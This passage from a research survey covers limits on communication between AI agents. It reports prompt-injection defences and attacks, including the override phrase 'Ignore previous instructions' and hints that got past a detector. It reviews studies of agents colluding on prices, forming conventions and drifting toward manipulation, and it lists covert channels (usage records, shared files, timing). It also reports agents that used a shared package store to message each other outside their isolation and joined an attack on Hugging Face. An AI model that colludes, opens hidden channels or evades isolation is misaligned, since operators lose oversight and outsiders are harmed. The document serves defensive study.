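| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The argument for security is that the forms have nowhere to put an instruction, and it applies to any attack of this kind. Jacob and colleagues took the measurements in the last column only to confirm that the systems worked as designed. The zeros there would be weak evidence by themselves, because each case used one fixed attack and a determined attacker would try many.

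Typed messages did not reduce performance in the two cases where the decision depended on a few scores or time slots. In the bug-fixing case, they reduced the number of fixes by about a third, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports. The message format also took considerable testing to get right.

### Converting another agent's prose

In these cases the untrusted text comes from people. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) covers text from an untrusted agent, such as one that a travel company runs to talk to its customers' assistants. The agent writes in prose, and a "language converter firewall" turns the prose into fields before the user's assistant sees it.

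In their worked example, the company's agent recommends the Marriott in Berlin, a four-star hotel at €145 a night with breakfast. It then remarks that the user seems to work in tech, asks for the employer's name so that it can look for a corporate discount, and asks about the user's budget. A language model converts all this into fields. An ordinary program then goes through them one by one:

- It keeps the star rating, because 4 is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the price, because it is a number.
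- It keeps "breakfast included: yes", because the schema allows "yes" and "no" there.
- It replaces the hotel's name with "hotel_1", and puts the real name back when the assistant replies.
- It deletes the request for the employer's name and the remark about corporate discounts, because the schema has no such fields.
- It keeps the question about the budget, which the schema does allow, as a plain "yes" in a field for that purpose.

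An attacker may trick the model that converts the text, but the program passes on only what the schema permits. For example, a hotel called "Ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3". Because the assistant doesn't see hotel names, it also can't use background information about a hotel such as the Marriott.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. In the security attacks, the outside agent tried to make the assistant do something the user didn't want, such as send an email or go over budget. When GPT-5 planned trips, these attacks succeeded 55% of the time without protection and 1% with the converter. The assistant's plans covered 94% of what the user had asked for with the converter and 95% without it, and a GPT-5 judge rated the plans made with it slightly higher. With both the converter and a second firewall for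 private data, the success rate across all three subjects fell from 60% to 3%.

These schemas have between 112 and 217 fields, far more than the bug-fixing form. They suit subjects where a designer can list most of what anyone needs to say. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the approach to work less well for writing code or open-ended problem solving, where more of the fields would have to hold text.

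### Short hints in plain English

Hu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the typed system, tried capping the length of messages without fixing their type. For bug fixing, an Explore Agent reads the bug report and sends hints of up to 100 characters (800 bits as stored text) to a Safe Agent, which edits the code. The Explore Agent can also see everything the Safe Agent has done, so its hints need to contain only what the Safe Agent is missing.

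The pair fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent, and the success rate of a standard injection fell from 97% to zero. Jacob and colleagues used the same model on a similar selection of bugs and fixed 45%, so using plain English seems to recover most of the fixes lost with typed messages.

Hu and colleagues then tried a stronger attack, using an automated search to write persuasive hints and adding an order to the bug report that told the Explore Agent to copy one of them word for word. In a separate test of that order, the Explore Agent always obeyed. A detector blocked most of the malicious hints, but some got past it in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent eventually did the damage. None of the 11 attacks worked again when the researchers repeated each task five times, so luck played a large part, though an attacker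 who can try many times needs only one success.

All these designs assume that an attacker may fully control any model that reads the attacker's text, and the Explore Agent's obedience supports this assumption.

### Stopping text that copies itself

A message that spreads from agent to agent has to contain an instruction to copy it, along with whatever else the attacker wants done. A message limited to line numbers and categories can't contain either. A limit on length is less certain to work, because "Copy this line into every message you send." is only 43 characters. Hu and colleagues found that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long text, so a short instruction may often fail, but that depends on the model.

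Typed messages can stop an outbreak even if some agents still write to each other in prose. Suppose each infected agent writes to ten others that aren't yet infected, and one in five obeys. Each infection then causes two more, and the tenth round alone adds about a thousand. If six of the ten connections carry only typed messages, each infection causes 0.8 more on average, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five before it dies out.

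Typed messages stop harmful instructions only if those instructions have no other way to reach the agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between different agent systems through stored files, without any human action. Typed messages don't stop an agent from opening such a file, and they may direct it there. The bug-fixing form gives the privileged agent a file and a range of lines to look at. If an attacker can add text to the code, 31 bits are enough to lead the agent to an instruction of any length. Jacob and colleagues' design avoids this only as long as the code contains no such instructions.

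### Valid fields with false values

Typed messages stop instructions from passing between agents, but they can still carry false information. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model, and acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined agent to fill a typed message with irrelevant information. For example, the program that checks a hotel's price can confirm that it is a number, but not that anyone could book a room at that price.

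Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's worry about an oracle's "yes" also applies to typed messages, and in a group of agents a valid but false answer can also spread from one agent to the next. Suppose one agent wrongly reports that a software library has no known security holes. A second agent installs the library and reports that it has checked everything the program depends on, and a third releases the program to customers. The false claim passes through all three agents without any instruction to copy it, because their job is to pass on results.

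Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that removing the prose can make a lie harder to notice, because a made-up offer without pushy language gives the assistant fewer reasons for suspicion. They suggest checking numbers against trusted sources and having the assistant query implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. They also argue that fraud is an old problem, which markets handle with booking confirmations, reputation and the law. But agents inside one company usually have no comparable way to hold each other to account.

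Records of where each claim came from help with part of this. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that signing messages and tracking their origin reduced injection between agents by 91% in tests on a six-agent system. With such records, the operators in the library example could trace the false claim to the first agent, but they would still need another way to find out that it was false.

A sender can also mislead without lying. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded steered the user's choices. Most of these were in insurance, where the outside agent offered real products and add-ons that the user didn't need. Every field was valid, and the firewall couldn't distinguish an offer that suited the user from one that suited the company.

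A field can also influence a model without containing an instruction. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's metadata is one example. Another is the lists of numbers that pass a teacher model's traits to a model trained on them.

### Schemas with a free-text field

Many schemas used in practice have a field for comments, a summary or a description. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested such a schema at the security company Trend Micro. One agent read emails and filled in a form with the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. A second agent, which could send email, read only this form. The summary and the action items are free text, and a list of action items is an obvious place to hide an instruction.

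The experiment used 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single undefended agent. Malicious content got into 63.7% of the forms, but none of the attacks made the second agent send the email. Two attacks succeeded when there were two agents and no form, and 92 succeeded when there was a form but only one agent. So most of the protection came from separating the agent that read the emails from the agent that could send them.

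The defence that Cheng and Tsao describe as structural is structural only for the first agent, which could not send email whatever it read. The second agent could send email, and it often received the attacker's content. It did no harm because the text had lost its persuasive framing and the model didn't act on what was left. That is encouraging, but the result comes from one model (gpt-5-mini) and one set of attacks, none of them written to survive being summarised.

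*CapLite* (2026) describes a way to protect the most important fields while still allowing free text. Before an agent sends a message or changes anything, a program checks that each sensitive value, such as the recipient's address, exactly matches one in the user's own request. The body of the message is unrestricted, so an attacker who can't choose the recipient may still be able to influence what the message says. If the recipient is another agent, the attack can spread to that agent.

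A list of choices can bring back the same weakness if its entries are instructions. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from tasks such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A stranger's email can then make the agent do any of these. The designer has to consider what each entry will cause, as with an oracle's list of answers.

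### When every agent sends and receives

Nearly all of these systems protect only one side of the exchange. Jacob and colleagues place no restrictions on what the privileged agent sends to the quarantined agent. They reason that the quarantined agent has no control over which actions the system takes, so an attack on it would not harm the system. Abdelnabi and colleagues do restrict outgoing information, but to protect privacy. Their second firewall turns a home address into "Paris area" before the assistant sees it. The assistant still replies in prose, and nothing protects the company's agent from those replies.

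Cooperating agents usually send messages to each other, and most choose their own actions. If two such agents don't trust each other, both need to send typed messages, and each needs a quarantined helper to read any prose. Operators could avoid some of this by ranking agents by how trustworthy their inputs are. An agent that has read only trusted material could send prose to one that browses the web, which would be allowed to reply only in typed fields. Harmful instructions could then pass down the ranking but not up.

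This ranking measures what each agent has read, which is what matters if the attacker is an outsider. It doesn't measure what the agents themselves are trying to do. Someone who plants text in a bug report usually writes it once and can't see how the receiver reacts. A capable agent with its own aim knows the schema, sees the results and can adjust its next message. It doesn't need to insert an instruction because it can choose the values in the message, and it can also use its choice among valid messages as a signal.

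Suppose the quarantined agent in the bug-fixing system were trying to remove a security check. It could report "incorrect conditional logic" and give the lines where the check is. The planner or the program's tests might catch this, but the planner might also write a plan that loosens the check. If the judge had the same aim, it could then pick the most harmful of the three plans. The old bound works for the judge's choice because there are only three options. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, picking the worst of three raises the risk to at most three in a thousand. But the planner based all three plans on the quarantined agent's form, so there is no longer any reason to think that only one in a thousand is harmful.

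Abdelnabi and colleagues came closest to testing such a sender, since their outside agent had a hostile goal and could adapt over a conversation. But the experimenters had assigned that goal, and the assistant it faced served a user with different goals. Agents that run on the same model may share an aim. The receiver would then have no reason to resist, and the planner that has never read a stranger's text would be no more trustworthy than the agent that reads bug reports.

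## Can agents settle on a shared aim when each message says almost nothing?

Limits on messages are meant to block harmful ones, but a group of agents could also drift into harmful behaviour that no message describes.

Suppose twenty agents write software and review each other's work. A reviewer can send only a score from 1 to 8, which carries 3 bits. After a few weeks, the group might have acquired any of the following:

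- A convention. The agents might all use 7 to mean "fine, but add a test", although nobody chose 7 and 6 would have worked just as well.
- A coordinated outcome that harms outsiders. If agents repay low scores with low scores, they may all end up scoring generously, and the users get worse software.
- An aim that the group defends. If the operators added a strict reviewer, the other agents might send it only trivial changes, so that the generous scoring could continue.

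A defended aim is the clearest case of an emergent aim. It is also the hardest to correct, because replacing one agent would not end it. An observer can recognise it by disturbing the group, since agents with a shared aim would act against the disturbance even if this left them worse off. A convention, such as driving on the left, can also survive a disturbance, but only because each agent does best by doing what the others do.

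### Electing a leader with beeps

The beeping model in computer science allows about as little communication as possible. In every round, each device either beeps or listens. A listening device can detect whether there was a beep, but not which devices beeped or how many. The devices can still elect a leader, meaning that exactly one labels itself the leader and the rest label themselves non-leaders.

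Suppose every device can hear every other and each has a different number, written in binary. The devices go through the digits from left to right, one per round. Those whose digit is 1 beep, and the others listen. Any listener that hears a beep drops out. If the devices are 3 (011), 5 (101) and 6 (110), then 5 and 6 beep in the first round and 3 drops out. In the second round only 6 beeps, so 5 drops out. In the third round 6 listens, hears nothing and becomes the leader.

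With *n* devices numbered from 0, this takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. A thousand devices need 10 rounds and a million need 20. Devices without numbers can pick long random ones, which takes more rounds but makes a tie unlikely. If devices can hear only their neighbours, they have to pass each beep along, and the method needs up to about *D* × log₂ *n* rounds, where *D* is the number of rounds a beep takes to cross the network. For a thousand devices and a *D* of 20, that is 200 rounds. Narrow messages slow the group down, but agents that take ten seconds per round would still finish in about half an hour, well within the gap between daily checks.

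The three rounds together identify the leader, though no single beep does. Beep, beep, silence is 110 in binary, which is 6. An inspector could read this result from the transcript, but only by knowing the method.

The devices manage this because a programmer gave them all the same procedure beforehand. They show that a group can agree using one-bit messages, but not that agents without a procedure would find one. Copies of a language model have only their shared training to rely on, and experiments are needed to test whether that is enough.

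### One letter at a time

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of language-model agents play a naming game. Each interaction pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees its partner's choice and remembers its last five interactions. Its instructions describe a game between two players and don't mention a larger group.

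A letter from a list of ten carries at most 3.3 bits, so an agent's memory holds at most about 17 bits from other agents. This was enough for agents based on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in groups of 24, to all settle on one letter by the fifteenth population round. A population round is a unit of time that grows with the size of the group. Agents based on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of population rounds.

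In another version, the list contained only the letters Q and M, so each message carried one bit. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

The cause was how the agents reacted to their history. After failing to match twice, by playing M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases. In the reverse case, after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. Agents that treated the letters alike would have had the same rate in both cases. Asymmetries like this one added up over many interactions, and the group developed a bias that its members did not have when they started.

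This is a problem for operators who check agents one at a time. Each interaction has four possible pairs of letters, so an agent that remembers five interactions can have 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories. Ashery and colleagues mapped how Llama 3.1 agents respond to all of them. But someone who predicted the outcome from the agents' responses early in the game, treating every memory as equally likely, would have wrongly picked Q. To predict correctly, they would need to know which memories actually occur, and the way to find out is to run the agents as a group.

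Ashery and colleagues also took groups that had already agreed on one letter, added agents that always used the other, and looked for the smallest number of added agents that would make everyone else switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

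Some of these groups resisted a good deal of pressure, while Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any. But the naming game shows a convention, and the groups that resisted did so much as drivers keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses. An agent whose last five partners all played M earns most by playing M again, and it does nothing to bring a dissenter back into line. The experimenters also supplied the pressure to agree, since the game rewards matching.

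A convention about a letter is harmless, but it can make later messages more effective. Paul Revere needed an agreed code before one lantern could mean anything, and the beeping devices needed a procedure to follow. Agents that can form conventions through a narrow channel could in principle develop such a code themselves, though the letters in the naming game did not have to stand for anything.

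### One signal for the whole group

Agents can coordinate to some extent without sending each other anything. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden target number. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and then all of them received the same one bit of feedback, which told them whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents didn't know what the others had guessed or how many others there were.

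The task is hard for agents that think alike. If ten agents all guess 25 and then all guess 12, the sums are 250 and 120. As long as they all guess the same number, the sum will be a multiple of ten. To reach 123, some agents have to guess higher than others, and nobody can tell them which.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game and how to search. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added a request to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them. To detect coordination, Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error, and compared this with shuffled data. Only groups with the third set of instructions scored higher than the shuffled data. Agents in these groups also differed from each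 other more consistently, as if they had taken on roles.

However, the success rate did not differ significantly among the three. The statistics are also fragile. On one of Riedl's other tests, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a threshold that 5% should pass by chance, although the combined results were highly significant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts, and notes that performance improved only when agents both differed and stayed aligned.

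The instructions set the goal, so this is not an emergent aim. The experiment shows that agents can pursue a given goal together through a one-bit signal, and that a few sentences in the instructions can determine whether they do. Riedl found similar results with several other capable models, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

### Prices as the only signal

A price can also serve as a message, because competitors can see it. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs could learn to use these messages to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible price by trial and error. After long training, they punished price cuts by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again.

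Language models need no such training. In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one product for 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or reveal that the competitor was also an AI. Each agent could see both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Prices had two decimal places and a suggested ceiling, so each price could carry roughly 9 to 12 bits, depending on the currency unit.

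Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and prices exceeded the competitive level with both. The version that repeated the importance of profit brought the sellers close to the profit of a monopolist who owned both firms. The version that mentioned lower prices sell more led to lower prices. The main findings also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

The demand formula in the experiment shows why high prices can last. If each unit costs 1, two competing sellers would each charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. If both charged 1.92, each would earn about 34. A seller that cut its price to 1.47 while the other stayed at 1.92 would earn about 37, which is 3 more. But if the other seller then cut its price too, both would earn about 22 again. One period of retaliation would outweigh the gain from the cut, and a seller needs only one bit per period,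 "high" or "low", to threaten that retaliation.

The agents behaved roughly this way. When one lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own by less and less over several periods. Their notes occasionally mentioned price wars, in 239 of 88,419 sentences, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents' private notes were therefore part of the cause of the high prices, and a limit on messages doesn't restrict those notes.

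This is a coordinated outcome that harms outsiders, in this case customers. It also comes closer to an aim the group defends than anything in the naming game, because the sellers respond to a price cut in a way that loses them money in the short run. But each seller had instructions to make a profit, and high prices were a means to that. The evidence for a group aim would be stronger if the sellers kept prices high even when this was no longer profitable.

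Sellers can coordinate on more than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market between them.

Larger groups of sellers seem to have more trouble sustaining high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each group size, using a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Two sellers reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, three after 208 and four after 542. Five sellers never reached it. But smaller groups do not always sustain high prices more easily. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which four agents all charged the highest allowed price from period 74 onwards, while three agents in a similar run kept undercutting each other and raising prices again.

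The naming game scaled to 200 agents without trouble, and the difference is probably due to incentives. An agent that breaks a naming convention loses points, while a seller that undercuts the others gains, at least at first. With more sellers, there are also more who might undercut. A shared direction should therefore spread most easily through a narrow channel when each agent benefits from following it, whatever the others think of it. The generous reviewers fall between these two cases, since an agent can score others strictly and still hope for high scores itself.

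### A coarser price, or none

Bichler and colleagues came close to testing a message limit directly. They started with two agents that could charge any price and see both sellers' full price history. They then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. They scored prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit.

Restricting the agents to 21 possible prices, or 4.4 bits, left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the other seller's price roughly halved the score, as did replacing the detailed history with a summary, and doing both lowered it further. When the agents also chose a range of prices with probabilities, and revised it only every 50 periods, the score fell to 0.13. Shortening the detailed history had no such effect. Results varied widely between runs when the experimenters changed what the agents could see, so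 the halving is only a rough estimate.

Shrinking the message therefore had no effect, at least down to 4.4 bits, but removing it helped a good deal. This fits the fact that retaliation needs only one bit of information. The agents' written reasoning changed too. When they had full histories and visible prices, 96 to 99% of their notes discussed the competitor. That share fell to 3 to 6% with summaries and hidden prices, and the agents mostly wrote about which prices had sold well.

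The comparison isn't perfect, because a coarser price also leaves a seller fewer things to do. The naming game has a similar limitation, because a shorter list of letters also leaves fewer to agree on. Ashery and colleagues tried lists of 2, 6, 10 and 26 letters, and the groups agreed on a letter every time, with no dramatic difference in speed. An experiment that varied only the message limit would shrink the messages but keep the agents' choice of actions the same.

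Hiding the price did not fully isolate the sellers either. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see both prices with one that could see only its own sales and profits. The first agent often charged a high price, which let the second sell at fairly high prices too, and the second learned this from its own results. The market price averaged 0.26 late in the run, compared with a competitive range that ended at about 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36. Each agent's actions change what the other earns, which can carry information without any messages, much as shared files can.

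### Why separate systems might fail to agree

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that several oracles would stay honest if they couldn't communicate. If the operators put the same question to each oracle and compare the answers, a lie will go unnoticed only if every oracle tells the same one. There are many possible lies but only one truth, so each oracle can expect the others to tell the truth. This makes the truth a Schelling point, an option that people choose because it stands out when they have to match each other without talking. The scheme fails if the oracles find a way to communicate, which is hard to rule out with such intelligent systems.

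Comparing two oracles' answers is a weaker check when the answers are short. If a list has 1,001 possible answers and only one is true, two oracles that each pick a false answer at random will agree once in a thousand times. If the only options are "yes" and "no", two oracles that both answer falsely will always agree, even without coordinating. Operators who shorten the list to protect the reader therefore lose much of the value of comparing answers. They can partly make up for this by asking longer questions in several steps, but then the answers can combine, as they do with Armstrong and O'Rourke's pairs of oracles.

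The true answer also has to stand out more than any other. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, agents with no memory overwhelmingly chose A. Copies of one model can evidently match on an arbitrary answer without exchanging a single bit. If copies agree on which of two designs is better, and nobody can check the answer, their agreement may reflect only a shared bias.

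Eric Drexler's *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) argues more broadly that people who run several superintelligent systems can choose conditions that make collusion fail. Many people had assumed that such systems would inevitably collude and act as one. The people running them can use systems with different abilities, knowledge and goals, have some check others' work for faults, restrict communication between them, and prevent them from remembering earlier tasks. Collusion is fragile if any one member can gain by exposing it. A system that has never dealt with its partners and won't deal with them again has little reason to trust them and no way to repay a favour.

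The pricing agents break most of these conditions, since they remember many periods and face the same competitor throughout. Bichler and colleagues' results support Drexler in one respect, because prices fell when the agents learned less about each other. Using different kinds of agents lowered prices less reliably. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the sellers' pricing agents differed. In Bichler and colleagues' single runs with agents that received different information or chose prices in different ways, the price stayed above the competitive level in every two-seller market they describe, but three-seller markets that mixed two types of agent ended at or near it.

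Drexler's argument works best where agents need to trust each other. The agents in the naming game didn't need to, because none of them could gain by breaking the convention. Rewarding them for exposing each other would not have stopped the convention from forming, but taking away their memory would have, because they could not have learned which letter had worked.

### Measuring collusion in a cooperative team

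Sellers are rivals, but agents that work for the same operators are supposed to share a goal. Collusion then means that some members cooperate with each other at the expense of the job. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied this in simulated hospitals, software teams and meeting schedules. They relied mainly on regret, which compares what an agent earned with the most it could have earned by changing only its own decision:

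δ*ᵢ* = max *rᵢ*(*x*′*ᵢ*, *x*₋*ᵢ*) − *rᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *x*₋*ᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of the group's reward, *xᵢ* is its actual decision, *x*′*ᵢ* is any alternative it had, and *x*₋*ᵢ* is everyone else's decisions. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its members' average regret. If two colluders could each have earned 1 point more, and the others could each have earned 4 more, the advantage is 3. A language model also reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

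The two measures can disagree. Some agents plan to collude but don't act on it, and others gain an advantage although their messages look innocent. If agents are limited to a few bits, a judge that reads their messages would have almost no evidence. Regret depends only on what the agents do, so operators could still use it if the job has a reward they can write down and divide among the agents. That is realistic for scheduling meetings but much harder for writing software.

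In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 2. The researchers call this unprompted collusion. But if the private channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would go up about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. When the pair were instructed to maximise their joint reward, the advantage and the judge's score each rose in 15 models.

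Two agents can also gain a greater advantage without colluding, because an extra channel lets them plan better than the rest. In one of the private messages, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which most operators would welcome. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the added room to communicate.

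A coalition's success also depended on what its members controlled. In the hospital task, coalitions told to pursue their own goals did so more reliably if they included the agent in charge of shared resources. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions available and sometimes failed. An agent in a powerful position can do a lot of harm with few words, so operators have reason to restrict what it can do as well as what it can send.

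### What free conversation adds

If a group can still drift over a narrow channel, it might drift further over a wide one. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players talked freely and then chose whether to cooperate. One player answered yes/no questions measuring 12 traits before and after playing. The study covered four models and more than 3,500 games.

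In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions, which described them as competitive game players. In the others, one player had neutral instructions, one was told to value cooperation, and one was told to win by any means, including lies. The table shows how two traits of the neutral player changed, in percentage points. Machiavellianism is a willingness to manipulate others.

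| Model | Agreeableness, all neutral | Agreeableness, mixed group | Machiavellianism, all neutral | Machiavellianism, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

DeepSeek and Llama became less agreeable and more manipulative, especially in groups with a malicious player. Qwen moved slightly the other way, and gpt-oss hardly changed. Chang and colleagues call the harmful changes misalignment contagion. The term fits the mixed groups, where one player had bad intentions that could spread. The all-neutral games are more relevant to emergent aims because no player was instructed to lie or do harm. DeepSeek's answers still became more manipulative in those games, but the players knew they were competing and the games can reward selfish choices, so the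 games themselves may have caused the change.

The models didn't seem to hold on to their new traits, which looks more like drift than an aim the agents would defend. Chang and colleagues tried adding reminders before each of the player's turns. Repeating the original instructions made matters worse, and Llama's agreeableness then fell by 46 points. Adding statements that matched the model's own pre-game answers, such as that it is important to treat people with kindness, reduced the fall to 6 points.

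A message limit would have prevented the malicious player from arguing or making false promises, but players would still have seen each other's decisions. Each decision to cooperate or defect is a single bit, and a player whose partners keep defecting may become less trusting even without any messages. Every game included both messages and decisions, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the change.

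## Which channels does a limit on messages leave uncounted?

A message limit counts only what agents write to each other. Agents also learn about each other from shared files, from how long a reply takes and from what each of them does. The players in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, saw each other's decisions. The formal argument for oracles assumes perfect confinement, which rules out such channels. When agents share computers, files and budgets, operators have to find each channel and either close it or count it towards the limit.

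### Lampson's leaks in a group of agents

Three of Lampson's examples have close counterparts in a system where one agent may send another a single 5-bit message, a choice from 32 options.

An agent can send information through its usage record. Operators often log how many tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) each agent has used, and what they cost. If an agent can make its total any of 4,096 figures, and the receiver sees the exact figure, the record can carry 12 bits. Lampson noticed a similar leak in bills for computing time. If a service's owner pays the bill, the owner learns how much time the service used. The leak disappears if the customer pays instead. With agents, the operators can prevent the leak by keeping the usage record to themselves.

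Among agents, a shared file or task list plays the role of the file lock. Agents mark jobs as taken to avoid duplicating work, and an agent that may claim any of 32 open jobs makes a 5-bit choice that the whole group can see. Lampson suggested that the supervisor copy a locked file when another program wanted to write to it. The confined program would keep reading the copy, so the writer couldn't tell that anyone had been reading. Agents can also work on private copies of most files, but they can't divide up tasks using private copies of the task list.

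The load on the machine affects how long a reply takes. If the reply can arrive in any of 60 seconds, its timing can carry up to 5.9 bits, which is more than the message itself. Under Lampson's enforcement rule, the operators would release every reply at a fixed time after the request, which would make each one as slow as the slowest.

These three channels can add about 23 bits to the 5-bit message, for a total of 28. If *q* is one in a million, that is well past the point where the 2ᵇ × *q* bound becomes useless. The 23 bits are a maximum, because other work on the machine disturbs the timing and few agents can control their token count exactly. An operator who counts only the message could still miss more than four-fifths of the bits that get through.

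El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, list seven channels in systems where one agent hands out work to others: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and stored files. They measured three on 1,000 tasks involving private data, such as medical records. Over 4,979 runs, private details that the task didn't require appeared in messages between agents 68.8% of the time, in shared memory 46.7% and in final answers 27.2%. They counted accidental leaks too and tested old models such as GPT-4o, so the figures are better evidence of what agents pass on by default than of what they could pass on if they tried.

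Counting all three channels together raises the figure only to 68.9%, so almost every run that leaked at all leaked through the messages. This doesn't show that guarding the messages is enough, because nobody had limited them in these runs, and an agent that can't put a patient's record in a message may write it to shared memory instead. The seven channels also leave out timing and load.

### A message limit of zero

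Agents that aren't allowed to message each other can still communicate through shared state, as OpenAI has seen. OpenAI intends to isolate agents from one another in most of its training and testing, which amounts to a message limit of zero. In 2026, however, many of them had access to the same internal store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. At this stage they could write to the store without breaking into anything, using the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store in July, but within days agents had found another place in the store to leave new ones.

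Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

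The agents discovered each other partly because the store kept a trace of the packages that others had fetched. An agent could therefore reveal its presence just by reading, as with Lampson's file lock. OpenAI also found that such exchanges often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as memory for itself, and another agent found the note and realised it could communicate there too. So a channel can open without any sender intending it if agents keep notes where others can find them. OpenAI believes that the agents had carried over a habit from other training, in which they were allowed to work together.

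### Agents that call other agents

Lampson's transitivity rule requires anything a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. Suppose agent A may send agent B only 5 bits, but B can search the web. The 5-bit limit doesn't cover B's search queries, which are free text and could pass A's message and anything else in B's context to the search company. Under the rule, the operators have to restrict B's queries as well or use a search service they trust.

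The same applies to services that nobody thinks of as part of the conversation. If A can write to a package store and C can read from it, A can pass information to C, however tight the limit on their messages. A single store that a hundred agents can read and write connects all 4,950 pairs of them. OpenAI's store was neither trusted in Lampson's sense nor confined, because it kept whatever the agents wrote and let others read it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access had not been enough, because shared services can provide "transitive paths outside the intended environment". OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing those services.

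Software can enforce transitivity by tracking labels on data, as FIDES does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, warn that such tracking is easy to get wrong at its boundaries. They built an interpreter, a program that runs the agent's code and calls the language model, and used a proof checker to verify its security properties. Every agent that runs on the interpreter inherits the guarantee. In a banking test, the interpreter withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. Operators still have to prevent agents from bypassing the interpreter, for instance through a service that it doesn't track.

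### Adding up every channel

The most explicit attempt to count everything is a protocol that Tailor describes in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026). Under this protocol, an agent sends its message to a checker, which is a small program with fixed rules. The message enters the group's record, where it can influence other agents, only if it passes three kinds of check:

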